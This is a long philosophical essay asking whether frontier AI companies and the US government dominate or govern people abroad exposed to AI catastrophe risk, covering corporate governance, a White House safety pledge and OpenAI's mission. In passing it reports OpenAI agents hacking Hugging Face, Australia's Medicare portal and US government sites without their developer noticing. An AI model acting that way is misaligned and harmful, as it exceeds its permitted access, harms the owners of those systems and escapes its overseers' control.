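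Pettit could answer that domination isn't the only thing that matters, so she might sensibly prefer the board. That is true, but losing the board still wouldn't make her freer. Under a theory in which people's lack of control is objectionable, it should also be objectionable when nobody has control.

The flu is still a difficulty for Young, because people also produce epidemics collectively and could often prevent them by acting together. She could say that a structure counts only if it puts some groups systematically below others. Almost anyone can give anyone the flu, but only a few companies can put everyone at risk by training frontier models, and their owners collect most of the profits. That makes the AI race more like Sandy's housing market than like an epidemic.

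### Power that comes with a position

On an intermediate view, only agents dominate, but they do it through positions that a structure gives them. Gädeke's mugger is an example, because his power over women depends on a sexist society. Similarly, the housing shortage gives Sandy's landlord a power over Sandy that he wouldn't have in a town full of empty flats, even though he didn't cause the shortage and might go out of business if he charged far less than other landlords.

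On this view, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would take its place. A master dominates his slave even if an heir would inherit the slave on the master's death. Similarly, investors, chips and property law put certain companies in a position to train dangerous models, and whichever company holds that position has the power that goes with it. But a master can free his slave, whereas a developer that gives up its position can remove at most its own 2%.

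A position can also change the people who hold it. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, thinks this happened there. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes the company's leaders and staff as sincerely altruistic. But people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing it forward was desirable. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both could be right. If Zarkesh is, putting kinder people in charge of the companies would protect the woman in Nairobi less than she might hope.

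Competition leaves the companies some discretion. If it left them none, the intermediate view would be hard to apply, because they would have no arbitrary power. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. OpenAI paused its training, Anthropic chose to wait 14 days when it could have chosen 60, and Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

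Of the three views, the intermediate one therefore seems to fit the individual developers best. It explains why removing one of them may not help, and it still treats them as making choices. But on this view, each developer has power over a share of the risk, and nobody controls the total.

### Governments that could end the race

Perhaps somebody does control the total risk, because a few governments could end the race. Most of the world's new AI computing capacity goes to the United States and China. If four of the five developers are American and one is Chinese, the American government could reduce the total risk from 9.6% to 2% by shutting down its own developers, while the Chinese government could reduce it only to 7.8%. Together they could reduce it to zero, provided nobody else joined the race.

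This is a good reply for the United States. Pettit's crowd of strangers doesn't dominate anyone because it isn't yet an agent, but the American government already is one, and its officials know where the data centres are. It has the power to stop its companies even if it thinks the consequences would be too bad, especially if China carried on, just as the country with the asteroid rocket would still have the power to launch it if launching were ruinously expensive. And while that country is only a bystander, the American government encourages its companies to stay ahead of China.

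The reply is weaker if it means that governments could remove the danger. Yang notes that most AI risk is unlike the risk from nuclear weapons, which a handful of states keep in known places under a chain of command. Developers all over the world use Chinese models, which by September 2026 handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many models. Governments could stop companies from training more powerful models, but they have much less control over the risk from models whose files companies have already published.

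The United States and China are not a single agent either. Each can block a joint slowdown but can't impose one on the other. The talks they agreed to in September might one day lead to a shared plan, which would give them a joint power over the pace of AI that they don't have now. Amodei suggests they could agree on a speed limit for AI systems that build their own successors, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

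Such a treaty would make the woman in Nairobi safer, but it would leave her dependent on two governments she can't vote for. Linger (2017), in *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, uses Pettit's argument to show why this should trouble republicans. Pettit holds that only an external check, not a promise, can end one person's domination of another. Linger applies this to states that promise by treaty to restrain themselves, and so wants an independent authority above them.

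Linger also observes that power from abroad can affect individuals without going through their state. If a country closed its borders to everyone with blue eyes, it would control people all over the world without interfering with any of their governments. The AI race also bypasses governments. It endangers the woman in Nairobi even though nobody has told Kenya's parliament what to do, and she would be no safer if Kenya were fully independent.

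### Which decision the exposed would share in

Even if the race does subject the woman in Nairobi, she can only have a say in a decision, and nobody decided that the total risk should be 9.6%. The man who sealed his doomsday device posed a similar problem, because he had nothing left to decide. In the race, people are still making decisions, but each decision concerns only part of the danger.

If everyone exposed to the risk had a vote in one of the five companies, they could vote for it to stop, but that would reduce the total risk to 7.8% at best. They would also face the same rivals as the present management, and might reasonably vote to carry on if they expected a careless company to take over. Their real say in the company would then give them almost no say in how much danger they were in.

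They would do much better with a vote in all five companies at once, since they could tell them all to slow down together. But this would create a new body with control over the total, which is more than a share in five existing decisions. That control would last at least until a sixth company started up elsewhere.

Another possibility is to give exposed states a say in the body that sets the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. It also proposes that a body broader than any one coalition have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Kenya could then help make a decision that applied to every developer.

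But the all-subjected principle can't show that anyone ought to create such a body, because it covers only who should take part in a decision, not whether there should be one. If a village has no council, none of the villagers has been denied a vote on it. They may have excellent reasons to want a council, such as a river that keeps flooding, but those reasons don't come from the principle. Young argues that people who contribute to a structural injustice share a responsibility to change it, which is a different kind of reason. On that view, the developers and their governments should help to set up the institution, and the question of who votes in it would arise only afterwards.

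A defender of the principle could answer that refusing to decide is also a decision. If two landowners could set up the village council but refuse to, the other villagers can object that the landowners are deciding for everyone. Similarly, the woman could claim a say in whether the United States limits its own companies and whether it seeks an agreement with China. This is the best candidate for an existing decision that governs much of the total. The defender would still have to show that leaving her exposed to other people's risks is a way of ruling her, since the people the asteroid would hit also depend on whoever owns the rocket.

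Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but the exposed people don't all belong to a single society. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who should set the pace, and doesn't want it to be Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The judge in the September lawsuit could decide part of that question, which is whether the companies may agree to slow down. The plaintiffs are suing on behalf of Americans who pay for an AI subscription, so they don't represent the woman in Nairobi.

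## AI companies as private governments

Several writers think that technology companies now hold something like a state's power over people who never signed up for anything. Their view bears on the woman in Nairobi, who has no dealings with AI companies. If these companies govern anybody, she seems a less likely candidate than their employees, who take orders from them, or the subscribers who sued them in September, who have contracts with them.

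### Employees, users and outsiders

Anthropic tells its employees what to work on, and it can dismiss them. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can resign or refuse to help train it, though she may be dismissed for refusing. A California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. She can also complain to her managers, but they don't have to act on the complaint. At OpenAI, employees warned that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026), a commentary that cites the New York Times, reports that managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

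Anthropic also decides which models its users can have. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, and they have to apply for it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In April, the company had offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners, according to Stanger's *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026). Users who dislike the terms can switch to a rival, but Stanger points out that they can't take with them the months of context they have built up with one company's system.

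Anthropic decides how much risk to add to outsiders' lives, and its access tiers affect them too. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi has never bought any AI. Anthropic might be tricked into giving Mythos access to a criminal, who then attacks the hospital's computers. Or it might turn down a Kenyan security firm that could have used Mythos to find the hospital's weakness before an attacker did. The patients can't refuse either decision and will probably never hear about it.

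| | What Anthropic can decide | What they can refuse | Where they can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their tasks, their pay and whether they keep their jobs | A task, at the risk of dismissal, or the whole job | Managers, regulators and courts |
| Users | Which models they can use, for what and on what terms | The terms, by using another company's model or none | The company, consumer regulators and courts |
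| Outsiders | How much risk its models add to their lives, and who gets the most dangerous abilities | Nothing that changes the risk | Their own government, or a court if something has already happened |

Complaining through one's own government works only if that government knows about the problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September.

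### Who controls Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public, which sets out who makes the company's decisions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders control a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Their pledge to give away 80% of their stake in the company won't weaken that share. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. Their votes matter mainly if most of the founders can't agree, because the special share then follows the public vote.

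The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its trustees include the head of a global health charity and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The blogger Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

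So employees have some influence at the top of the company, at least when they side with the founders. If the woman in Nairobi bought a share, she would have a tiny claim on the profits and almost no say. The application warns buyers about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies give investors such warnings because investors might lose money.

### Anderson on the firm

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that most employers are governments. She defines a government as any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private to people who must obey it but have no say in how it runs and no standing to make it consider their interests. A state can therefore be a private government, as the United States was for women before they could vote. The ordinary American firm is a private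 government for its workers, because its managers give them orders, can demote or dismiss them, and aren't accountable to them.

Anderson rejects the common reply that workers can quit, likening it to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is harsh on Anthropic, whose engineers are well paid and could easily find other work. But they would still be subject to their managers' orders, as the happy servant was to her master's will.

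Anderson lists four things that protect people under any government: being able to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and a voice. She thinks workers need all four and that nothing can replace a voice. Another argument for workplace democracy, presented in *Trust the system* (Blog of the APA, 2026), is that people who spend their working lives carrying out other people's plans get little practice at governing themselves.

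The woman in Nairobi would benefit from these four protections at least as much as an engineer would, but that doesn't make her Anthropic's subject. Under Anderson's definition, a government gives orders, and Anthropic doesn't give her any.

This argument has an odd result when the workplace produces a worldwide danger. Suppose Anthropic's engineers won the right to vote on company policy because their managers give them orders. They could then vote on the next training run and help decide how much risk everyone in Kenya faces, even though their claim to that vote would have nothing to do with the risk. The Bavarian sausage law had the same fault, since it gave sausage makers a say but excluded the people who ate the sausages.

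### Comparing companies with states

Some legal scholars go further than Anderson and compare technology companies with states. Frank Pasquale says these companies have acquired functional sovereignty, which is rule over an activity rather than a territory. His main example is Amazon, which writes the rules for the merchants who sell through it, settles their disputes with customers, and can expel a merchant whose livelihood depends on it. Julie Cohen likewise compares the dominant platforms to sovereign states, with their users as the population and their own diplomacy.

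Amazon's merchants signed up, however, even if they had little choice. Stanger offers a better precedent for power over people who never joined. The East India Company was a private business, but in the 18th century it had its own armies, and it taxed and judged millions of people, hardly any of whom were its shareholders or employees. So a company can rule outsiders. But the East India Company did so by taxing, judging and fighting them, and Anthropic does none of those things in Nairobi.

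Stanger's own complaint is mostly about users. She worries that AI is becoming the way people read, remember and make up their minds, on terms set by a few firms. She thinks people who can't leave a system are its subjects rather than its citizens, so she wants users to be able to move their data to a rival. That wouldn't help the woman in Nairobi, who has no data to move. Whether people can leave also seems to be the wrong test of subjection, since Italians who could emigrate were still Mussolini's subjects.

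Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) comes closest to her case. It applies Pettit's republican theory to advertising and social media. Hamilton imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on his other devices don't spoil the surprise for his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes what he does because of what the algorithm might do, much as a slave flatters his master. Hamilton argues that deleting their accounts wouldn't free people like him, because social media would still influence other voters, and through them the politicians and laws that everyone has to live with.

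Hamilton gives examples in which companies made decisions for whole populations. Myanmar's army used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to block it. The Rohingya had no control over that decision, which affected even those without Facebook accounts. In the United States, OpenAI ended a chatbot's campaign for mayor by cutting off access for the man who had built it. Hamilton thinks no single country can hold such companies to account, because they operate in many countries and change their products faster than legislators can respond.

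This does show that someone can avoid a company's products and still be under its power. It is less clear that the theory covers a training run. Hamilton's companies dominate people by shaping what they think and do, and the man with the ring adjusts his behaviour to the power over him. The woman in Nairobi has no reason to adjust hers, because nothing she does will please Anthropic or lower the risk. Hamilton also takes from Pettit's early work the idea that unjust interference is "a more or less intentional attempt" to make someone's choices worse, so accidentally taking a stranger's favourite seat on a train doesn't count. A catastrophe that the developers were trying to prevent might not count either. Under Pettit's later definition, though, knowingly raising a risk is enough, so the decision to go ahead with the training run would count.

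The access tiers are a better example of a company doing a state's work. Governments normally decide who may keep explosives or dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic decides who may use an AI system with comparable dangers. But this doesn't make Anthropic the ruler of everyone it protects. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions makes the neighborhood safer without governing it, though the pharmacist applies a legislature's rules, while Anthropic largely writes its own. Stanger accepts that holding back the April model may have been responsible, and that nobody should give such abilities to unverified strangers. She objects that one firm decided this alone, without public deliberation or accountability.

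### The case for stopping at employees

Even if companies have great power over outsiders, it doesn't follow that outsiders should share equally in a company's decisions. The argument rests on four possible reasons for including people in a decision: it affects them, they share an identity with the other members, they have to obey the result, or including them would improve it. Only the first clearly applies to outsiders. The other three apply to employees, who share a culture and a purpose, have to follow their managers' instructions unless they are prepared to be sidelined or leave, and know the technology. So a company may owe outsiders a modest hearing, but not the same authority as its employees.

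People who want to "democratise" AI face a dilemma. If they only want companies to ask outsiders for their views, they are asking for little, because companies already do this when they invite the public to try a new product. If they want outsiders to have as much authority as employees, they need to explain why an organisation should treat strangers as members.

The argument is persuasive when applied to a chatbot's appearance or features. But it assumes an ordinary product, and some of its steps are weak if the product might kill everyone.

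The more united Anthropic's employees are, the more easily they may overlook outsiders, who share the danger but gain nothing from the company's success. Shared identity is supposed to help because people who feel they belong together listen to one another and don't just pursue their own interests, but these employees also share an interest in Anthropic succeeding.

Technical knowledge also settles less than it seems to. Engineers are better than most people at estimating whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2% or 0.2%, but that doesn't make them better at judging whether a 2% chance is worth accepting. An engineer in San Francisco has no special insight into what the woman in Nairobi would risk her life for.

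Giving outsiders a modest hearing makes sense if their interest in the outcome is modest. Here the woman's interest is as large as an employee's, since both would die.

The point about obedience still holds, since the woman takes no orders from Anthropic. But catastrophic risk strengthens her claim under the all-affected principle, which does not depend on obedience.

Supporters of the argument admit that giving power to employees is also dangerous, because the staff of a democratically run company might unanimously support something reckless, and their vote would make it look more legitimate. Citizens would then have to restrain the company through the state. This is a reasonable answer for a Californian, but a Kenyan would again be relying on other people's votes.

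### The White House commitment

In September 2026, the American government chose to rely on voluntary restraint by AI companies. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

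The commitment has four parts. Each company should:

- use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give a team enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems
- hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to read the internal and external reports.

Trump called the AI self-regulation pledge "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it isn't legally enforceable and quotes him as saying that the companies are "going to police themselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any means of enforcement. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but according to Görgen he named no members and set no powers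 or timetable. According to the pledge, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

People can usually appeal to a constitution against those who govern them. The document described as "almost like a constitution" in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) offers no such appeal to someone who suspects that a company has ignored its auditor, whether that person lives in California or Kenya. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports.

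Facebook tried something similar in 2020, when it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people could post. It eventually provided more than $200 million for the board. In January 2025, Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that when a company creates its own overseer, it also decides what the overseer may look at.

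The commitment could still make people safer. An auditor who finds that nobody is monitoring a model during tests may embarrass a board into fixing the problem, and the woman in Nairobi would benefit as much as anyone. The commitment gives her some protection as long as the companies keep their word, but it gives her no control over them.

### Who authorised the companies

Companies already take part in making international rules on AI, so perhaps they could help give people like her a voice. Erman and Furendal doubt this in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They distinguish three sources of influence. A company has epistemic authority if officials trust it to say what is true about AI, and market authority if its economic weight lets it shape their decisions. Charities and campaign groups often have moral authority instead, because people generally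 approve of their aims.

None of this entitles anyone to decide for other people. For Erman and Furendal, a "democratic agent" must be authorised by voters or by a body that voters have authorised. EU citizens elect the European Parliament, for example, and elected governments appoint the European Commission. Organisations outside government can also be authorised, as the International Committee of the Red Cross is by the Geneva Conventions to monitor whether states follow the laws of war. But states have usually delegated such tasks to charities, not companies. An AI company that joins a discussion about regulation represents only itself, even if it passes on the public's worries or has a legal purpose like Anthropic's, which Willison (2026) quotes as developing AI "for the long term benefit of humanity".

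Erman and Furendal allow companies a smaller role as "agents of democracy". A company can strengthen democratic values such as openness and accountability in its own decisions, provided it isn't just trying to look good. This may help create the conditions for democratic control later, but it is not itself democratic control.

The White House commitment is a test of this distinction. Americans can delegate only the authority they have, and they have none to decide on behalf of Kenyans. This limit applies even if, as someone could argue, American voters indirectly authorised the companies to regulate themselves by electing the president who signed the commitment. The commitment also does little for openness if the audit reports stay inside the company. It would do more if companies published the reports or sent them to the governments of exposed countries.

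Erman and Furendal's argument doesn't settle whether AI companies rule anyone, because it relies on the all-affected principle. They say AI governance is democratic to the extent that the people AI affects can decide its goals together. Someone who thinks only subjection gives people a claim to a say could agree that nobody authorised Anthropic to act for the woman in Nairobi, but argue that it doesn't need her authorisation because it isn't governing her.

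### Whether the state rules her instead

A company can train models only because a state lets it. The state registers the company, enforces its contracts and protects its data centres, and could stop. On this view, Anthropic is more like a licensed driver than a government, and if anyone rules the woman in Nairobi, it is the United States. Görgen's description of the September commitment fits this view, because he says Trump's signature turned self-regulation into state policy.

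A company can rule people even when it holds its power under licence from a state. The East India Company got its powers from the British state, which eventually took them over, but the Company's officials still governed the people whose taxes they collected. Telling those people that Parliament was their real ruler would not have answered their complaints about the Company, although Parliament certainly shared the blame.

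How closely the state supervises the companies it has licensed also matters. Stanger explains that under an executive order of 2 June 2026, AI companies can voluntarily give the American government up to 30 days' early access to models that the National Security Agency selects through classified tests. Companies that don't volunteer keep their models to themselves until release. Görgen adds that in the middle of the year OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator without OpenAI noticing, until Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. The government could shut OpenAI down, but it doesn't decide from week to week how much risk the company takes.

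A deeper problem is that the objection concerns only where the power comes from. If Anthropic doesn't rule the woman in Nairobi because it gives her no orders, then the United States doesn't rule her by letting Anthropic continue, since it gives her no orders either. She is subject to neither on the legal-authority reading, but on the domination account she may be at the mercy of both, because Anthropic decides whether to start a training run and the United States decides whether to stop it.

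These answers would have her appeal to different institutions. If the company rules her, she should ask for a share in controlling it. Anthropic's trust has an empty seat, but a Kenyan trustee whom she hadn't chosen would be no more answerable to her than the other four, and the founders and employees could overrule the trust anyway. Even if exposed countries could fill the seat themselves, they would gain some influence over only one of several developers. The American government can bind all the developers in the United States, but she has no vote there, so she would probably need Kenya's government to speak for her.

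Someone abroad who objects to these risks may need to address both the AI companies and the US government, because they make different decisions. Anthropic chooses who gets access to Mythos, so a Kenyan security firm that it turns down should ask Anthropic for reasons and a review. OpenAI knew in August that its agent had broken into Medicare, so Australia could reasonably expect to hear about it from OpenAI, and sooner than it did. But someone who wants every American developer to wait before the next large training run has to ask the US government, which in September left that decision to the companies.

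## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity as a claim to represent it

OpenAI has said since its founding that it works to benefit all of humanity. If that means it acts on humanity's behalf, then it acts on behalf of a woman in Nairobi who never asked it to. She could see it as something like a trustee, or as a stranger making decisions in her name.

### How the promise changed

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with a billion dollars in pledges from Elon Musk and other donors. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. The founders couldn't predict when human-level AI would arrive, but when it did, they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

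They also wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the announcement text that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely".

In 2016, Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. This is almost exactly the Nairobi woman's complaint. The election never took place. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses Altman of lying, but he may have really had the plan and later dropped it.

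OpenAI made its strongest statement in its 2018 Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own in some matter, as a trustee must with a child's inheritance. OpenAI also promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A year later, OpenAI set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn.

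OpenAI's current mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and who can hold it to that promise probably matters more than the loss of the word "safely" from its tax filings, which critics have emphasized. OpenAI used to state in those filings that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts, noticed that "safely" was missing from the filing for 2024. Gioino (2026) reports fears that OpenAI will now care less about safety and more about profit. But OpenAI had already used nearly the same sentence as the current mission in the Charter, next to a section on safety, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes it from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which carry more legal weight than a tax form.

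Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, doesn't mention a fiduciary duty. He writes that society should make key decisions about AI "via democratic processes", so that AI labs don't make them alone. In an earlier interview, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he imagined governments and international institutions writing a document that developers would follow. He now wants somebody else to make the rules, whereas in 2016 he wanted people to elect a board. The new approach may be more sensible, since a vote in one company would do little about the risk from its rivals, but OpenAI can't deliver it by itself.

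### Who can enforce the promise

In 2024, OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, investigated. In October 2025 they allowed a different plan, in which the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions, which include these:

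- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders would earn.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must publish the Charter, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission.

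Delaware's attorney general represents the people whom a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that in OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity". So the woman in Nairobi already has a legal representative against OpenAI. But she can't instruct or replace this representative, who is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people.

California's attorney general signed the agreement on behalf of the people of California. It keeps both the Foundation's and the company's headquarters in the state and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay among the concessions he won. He was guarding a gift to humanity, but he also bargained for something that mainly benefits Californians, as might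 be expected of an official they elected. The safety committee's powers, which he also secured, could protect people anywhere.

Both officials have since acted against OpenAI. Delaware has served it with an investigative subpoena after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*). Its suit names the Foundation as well as the company, but the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that never promised to benefit humanity. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. If California wins, patients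 abroad may be safer, but the state could settle the case without consulting them.

The Foundation's board could enforce the mission from inside. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the board's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. An earlier board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The California agreement also lets the board give up control altogether by parting with the special shares that carry it.

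Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, asking for $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure. Fortune (2026) reports that he lost in May because he had sued too late. The Daily Journal reports that the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and that his lawyer plans to appeal. So the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. The woman in Nairobi probably wouldn't even get to trial, because American courts rarely let members of the public sue a charity just because they are among the people it aims to help.

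### Representing people who did not choose you

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as something people claim, not only something they win in elections. In his account, the person making the claim presents someone, often themselves, or a group as standing for certain people. They also offer an audience a picture of those people, which may not be accurate. For example, a campaigner might tell television viewers that she speaks for tenants who want rent controls, even though some tenants think rent controls would make flats harder to find.

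OpenAI presents itself as acting for a humanity that would share in the benefits of AGI, though some people would rather nobody built it. The audience for this claim has changed. In 2015 the founders hoped that their goal would matter to "the best in the field", whom they presumably wanted to recruit. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) described the same mission to California's attorney general, who was reviewing its restructuring. The woman in Nairobi belongs to the humanity in these documents but was hardly their intended reader. For Saward, a claim's legitimacy depends on whether the people it is about accept it under reasonable conditions. A recruit or an official can't accept it for her, and if she never heard the claim, her silence doesn't show whether she accepts it.

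Laura Montanaro defends some self-appointed representatives in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017). Elections leave out many of the people a decision affects, especially those abroad, and a charity or campaigner can bring their interests into the discussion. But this is democratically legitimate only if those people can authorise the representative and hold it to account. They can do so without elections, for example by joining the organisation, protesting against it, or publicly disowning it. The arrangement is a problem when someone else, such as donors, has the power to reward and punish the representative.

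In 2023 OpenAI's staff got the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman in less than a week, and nobody outside the company had comparable power. The elected board that Altman described in 2016 would have been a real answer to Montanaro, because it would have given some outsiders a vote. But someone would first have had to decide which "wide swaths of the world" could vote, and everyone else would still have had no say.

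In *Speaking for Others* (2024), Wendy Salkin argues that someone becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, even if neither they nor the group agreed to it. After the educator Booker T. Washington gave a speech in Atlanta in 1895, many white Americans treated him as the spokesman for Black Americans, although W. E. B. Du Bois and others came to reject much of what he stood for. The role gave him power over people who hadn't chosen him, because his audience might act on what he said. Salkin thinks representatives with such power have duties to the group, including to consult it, be open with it and listen to its criticism.

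On this account, OpenAI can't make itself humanity's representative by writing a mission statement. When American senators question Altman, they presumably treat him as the head of a company. But if governments held a summit on AI, invited OpenAI and left out Kenya on the grounds that OpenAI's mission already covered Kenyans, OpenAI would be representing the woman in Nairobi whether or not it wanted to. She would be worse off than if its mission had never included her, and Smith's warning about letting dominators speak for the dominated would apply.

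### From acting for people to ruling them

Someone who thinks that the mission matters to subjection could argue as follows:

1. OpenAI says that it acts for humanity.
2. It makes choices for humanity that nobody can opt out of, so they bind people in effect.
3. Anyone who makes binding choices for others without their authorisation rules them, or at least has to answer to them.
4. So OpenAI rules people who never authorised it, or at least has to answer to them.

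Truthdig comes close to the stronger conclusion. It calls it "a form of tyranny" to build such a powerful technology without people's permission.

Acting "for" humanity can mean acting for its benefit or on its behalf. A charity that digs wells in Kenya works for the villagers' benefit, and a vaccine maker may hope to benefit everyone alive, but neither represents the people it aims to help. In most of what it has written about its mission, OpenAI claims only to work for humanity's benefit.

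The Charter claims more, because a trustee makes decisions on someone else's behalf. But a trustee gets this power from somebody who was entitled to give it. A father can leave money in trust for his daughter because the money is his. OpenAI's donors could likewise put a billion dollars in trust for humanity, but not the Nairobi woman's safety, which wasn't theirs. The language of fiduciary duty therefore suits what OpenAI does with its money and its models much better than it suits the risks it takes with other people's lives.

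"Bind" is just as ambiguous, since a training run binds the woman only in the sense that she has to live with the result. Still, the idea that OpenAI chooses for her has some merit. An ordinary vaccine maker leaves people free to refuse the injection. If it instead released a vaccine that spread from person to person like a cold, protected almost everyone, and had a small chance of mutating into something deadly, it would be making a choice that each person would otherwise have made for herself. Oberdiek would say that it had claimed an authority over their lives that it doesn't have. The two cases differ in whether people can refuse, not in the maker's mission.

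A frontier training run is more like the spreading vaccine than the injection. But the vaccine maker still doesn't give anyone orders, so it would be strange to call it the government of the people the vaccine reaches.

You can also act for people without their authorisation and without ruling them. Suppose a storm damages your neighbour's roof while she is abroad, and you hire a builder to mend it. You have no authority to do this, but you aren't ruling her. Many legal systems in continental Europe have rules for this situation that go back to Roman law. In German law, for example, you must act as she would probably want, tell her as soon as you can, wait for her decision unless waiting is dangerous, and account to her for what you did.

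The weaker conclusion seems right to me, and it requires more than it first appears to. If OpenAI owed the woman what you owe your neighbour, it would have to tell her about a dangerous training run beforehand and wait for her answer. OpenAI might reply that waiting is dangerous because its rivals won't wait. You could say something similar about the rain coming through the roof, but you didn't cause the rain, whereas OpenAI is one of the companies making the race dangerous.

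The comparison fails once the neighbour answers. If she tells you to leave the roof alone, you should stop, but eight billion people won't give OpenAI a single answer. Häggström's objection to requiring everyone's consent applies here too. A duty to be accountable to humanity is therefore hard to fulfil unless some institution can receive humanity's answer and reply to it, and OpenAI's sincerity isn't enough to create a suitable one.

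### A developer that promises nothing

If one of OpenAI's rivals trained an identical model with the same chance of catastrophe, and said publicly that it was doing so purely for profit, the woman in Nairobi would be in the same danger from both companies and have no control over either. If OpenAI dominates her, so does the rival. On Beckman's view, neither company subjects her to its authority, because a promise to benefit her isn't a claim that she must obey.

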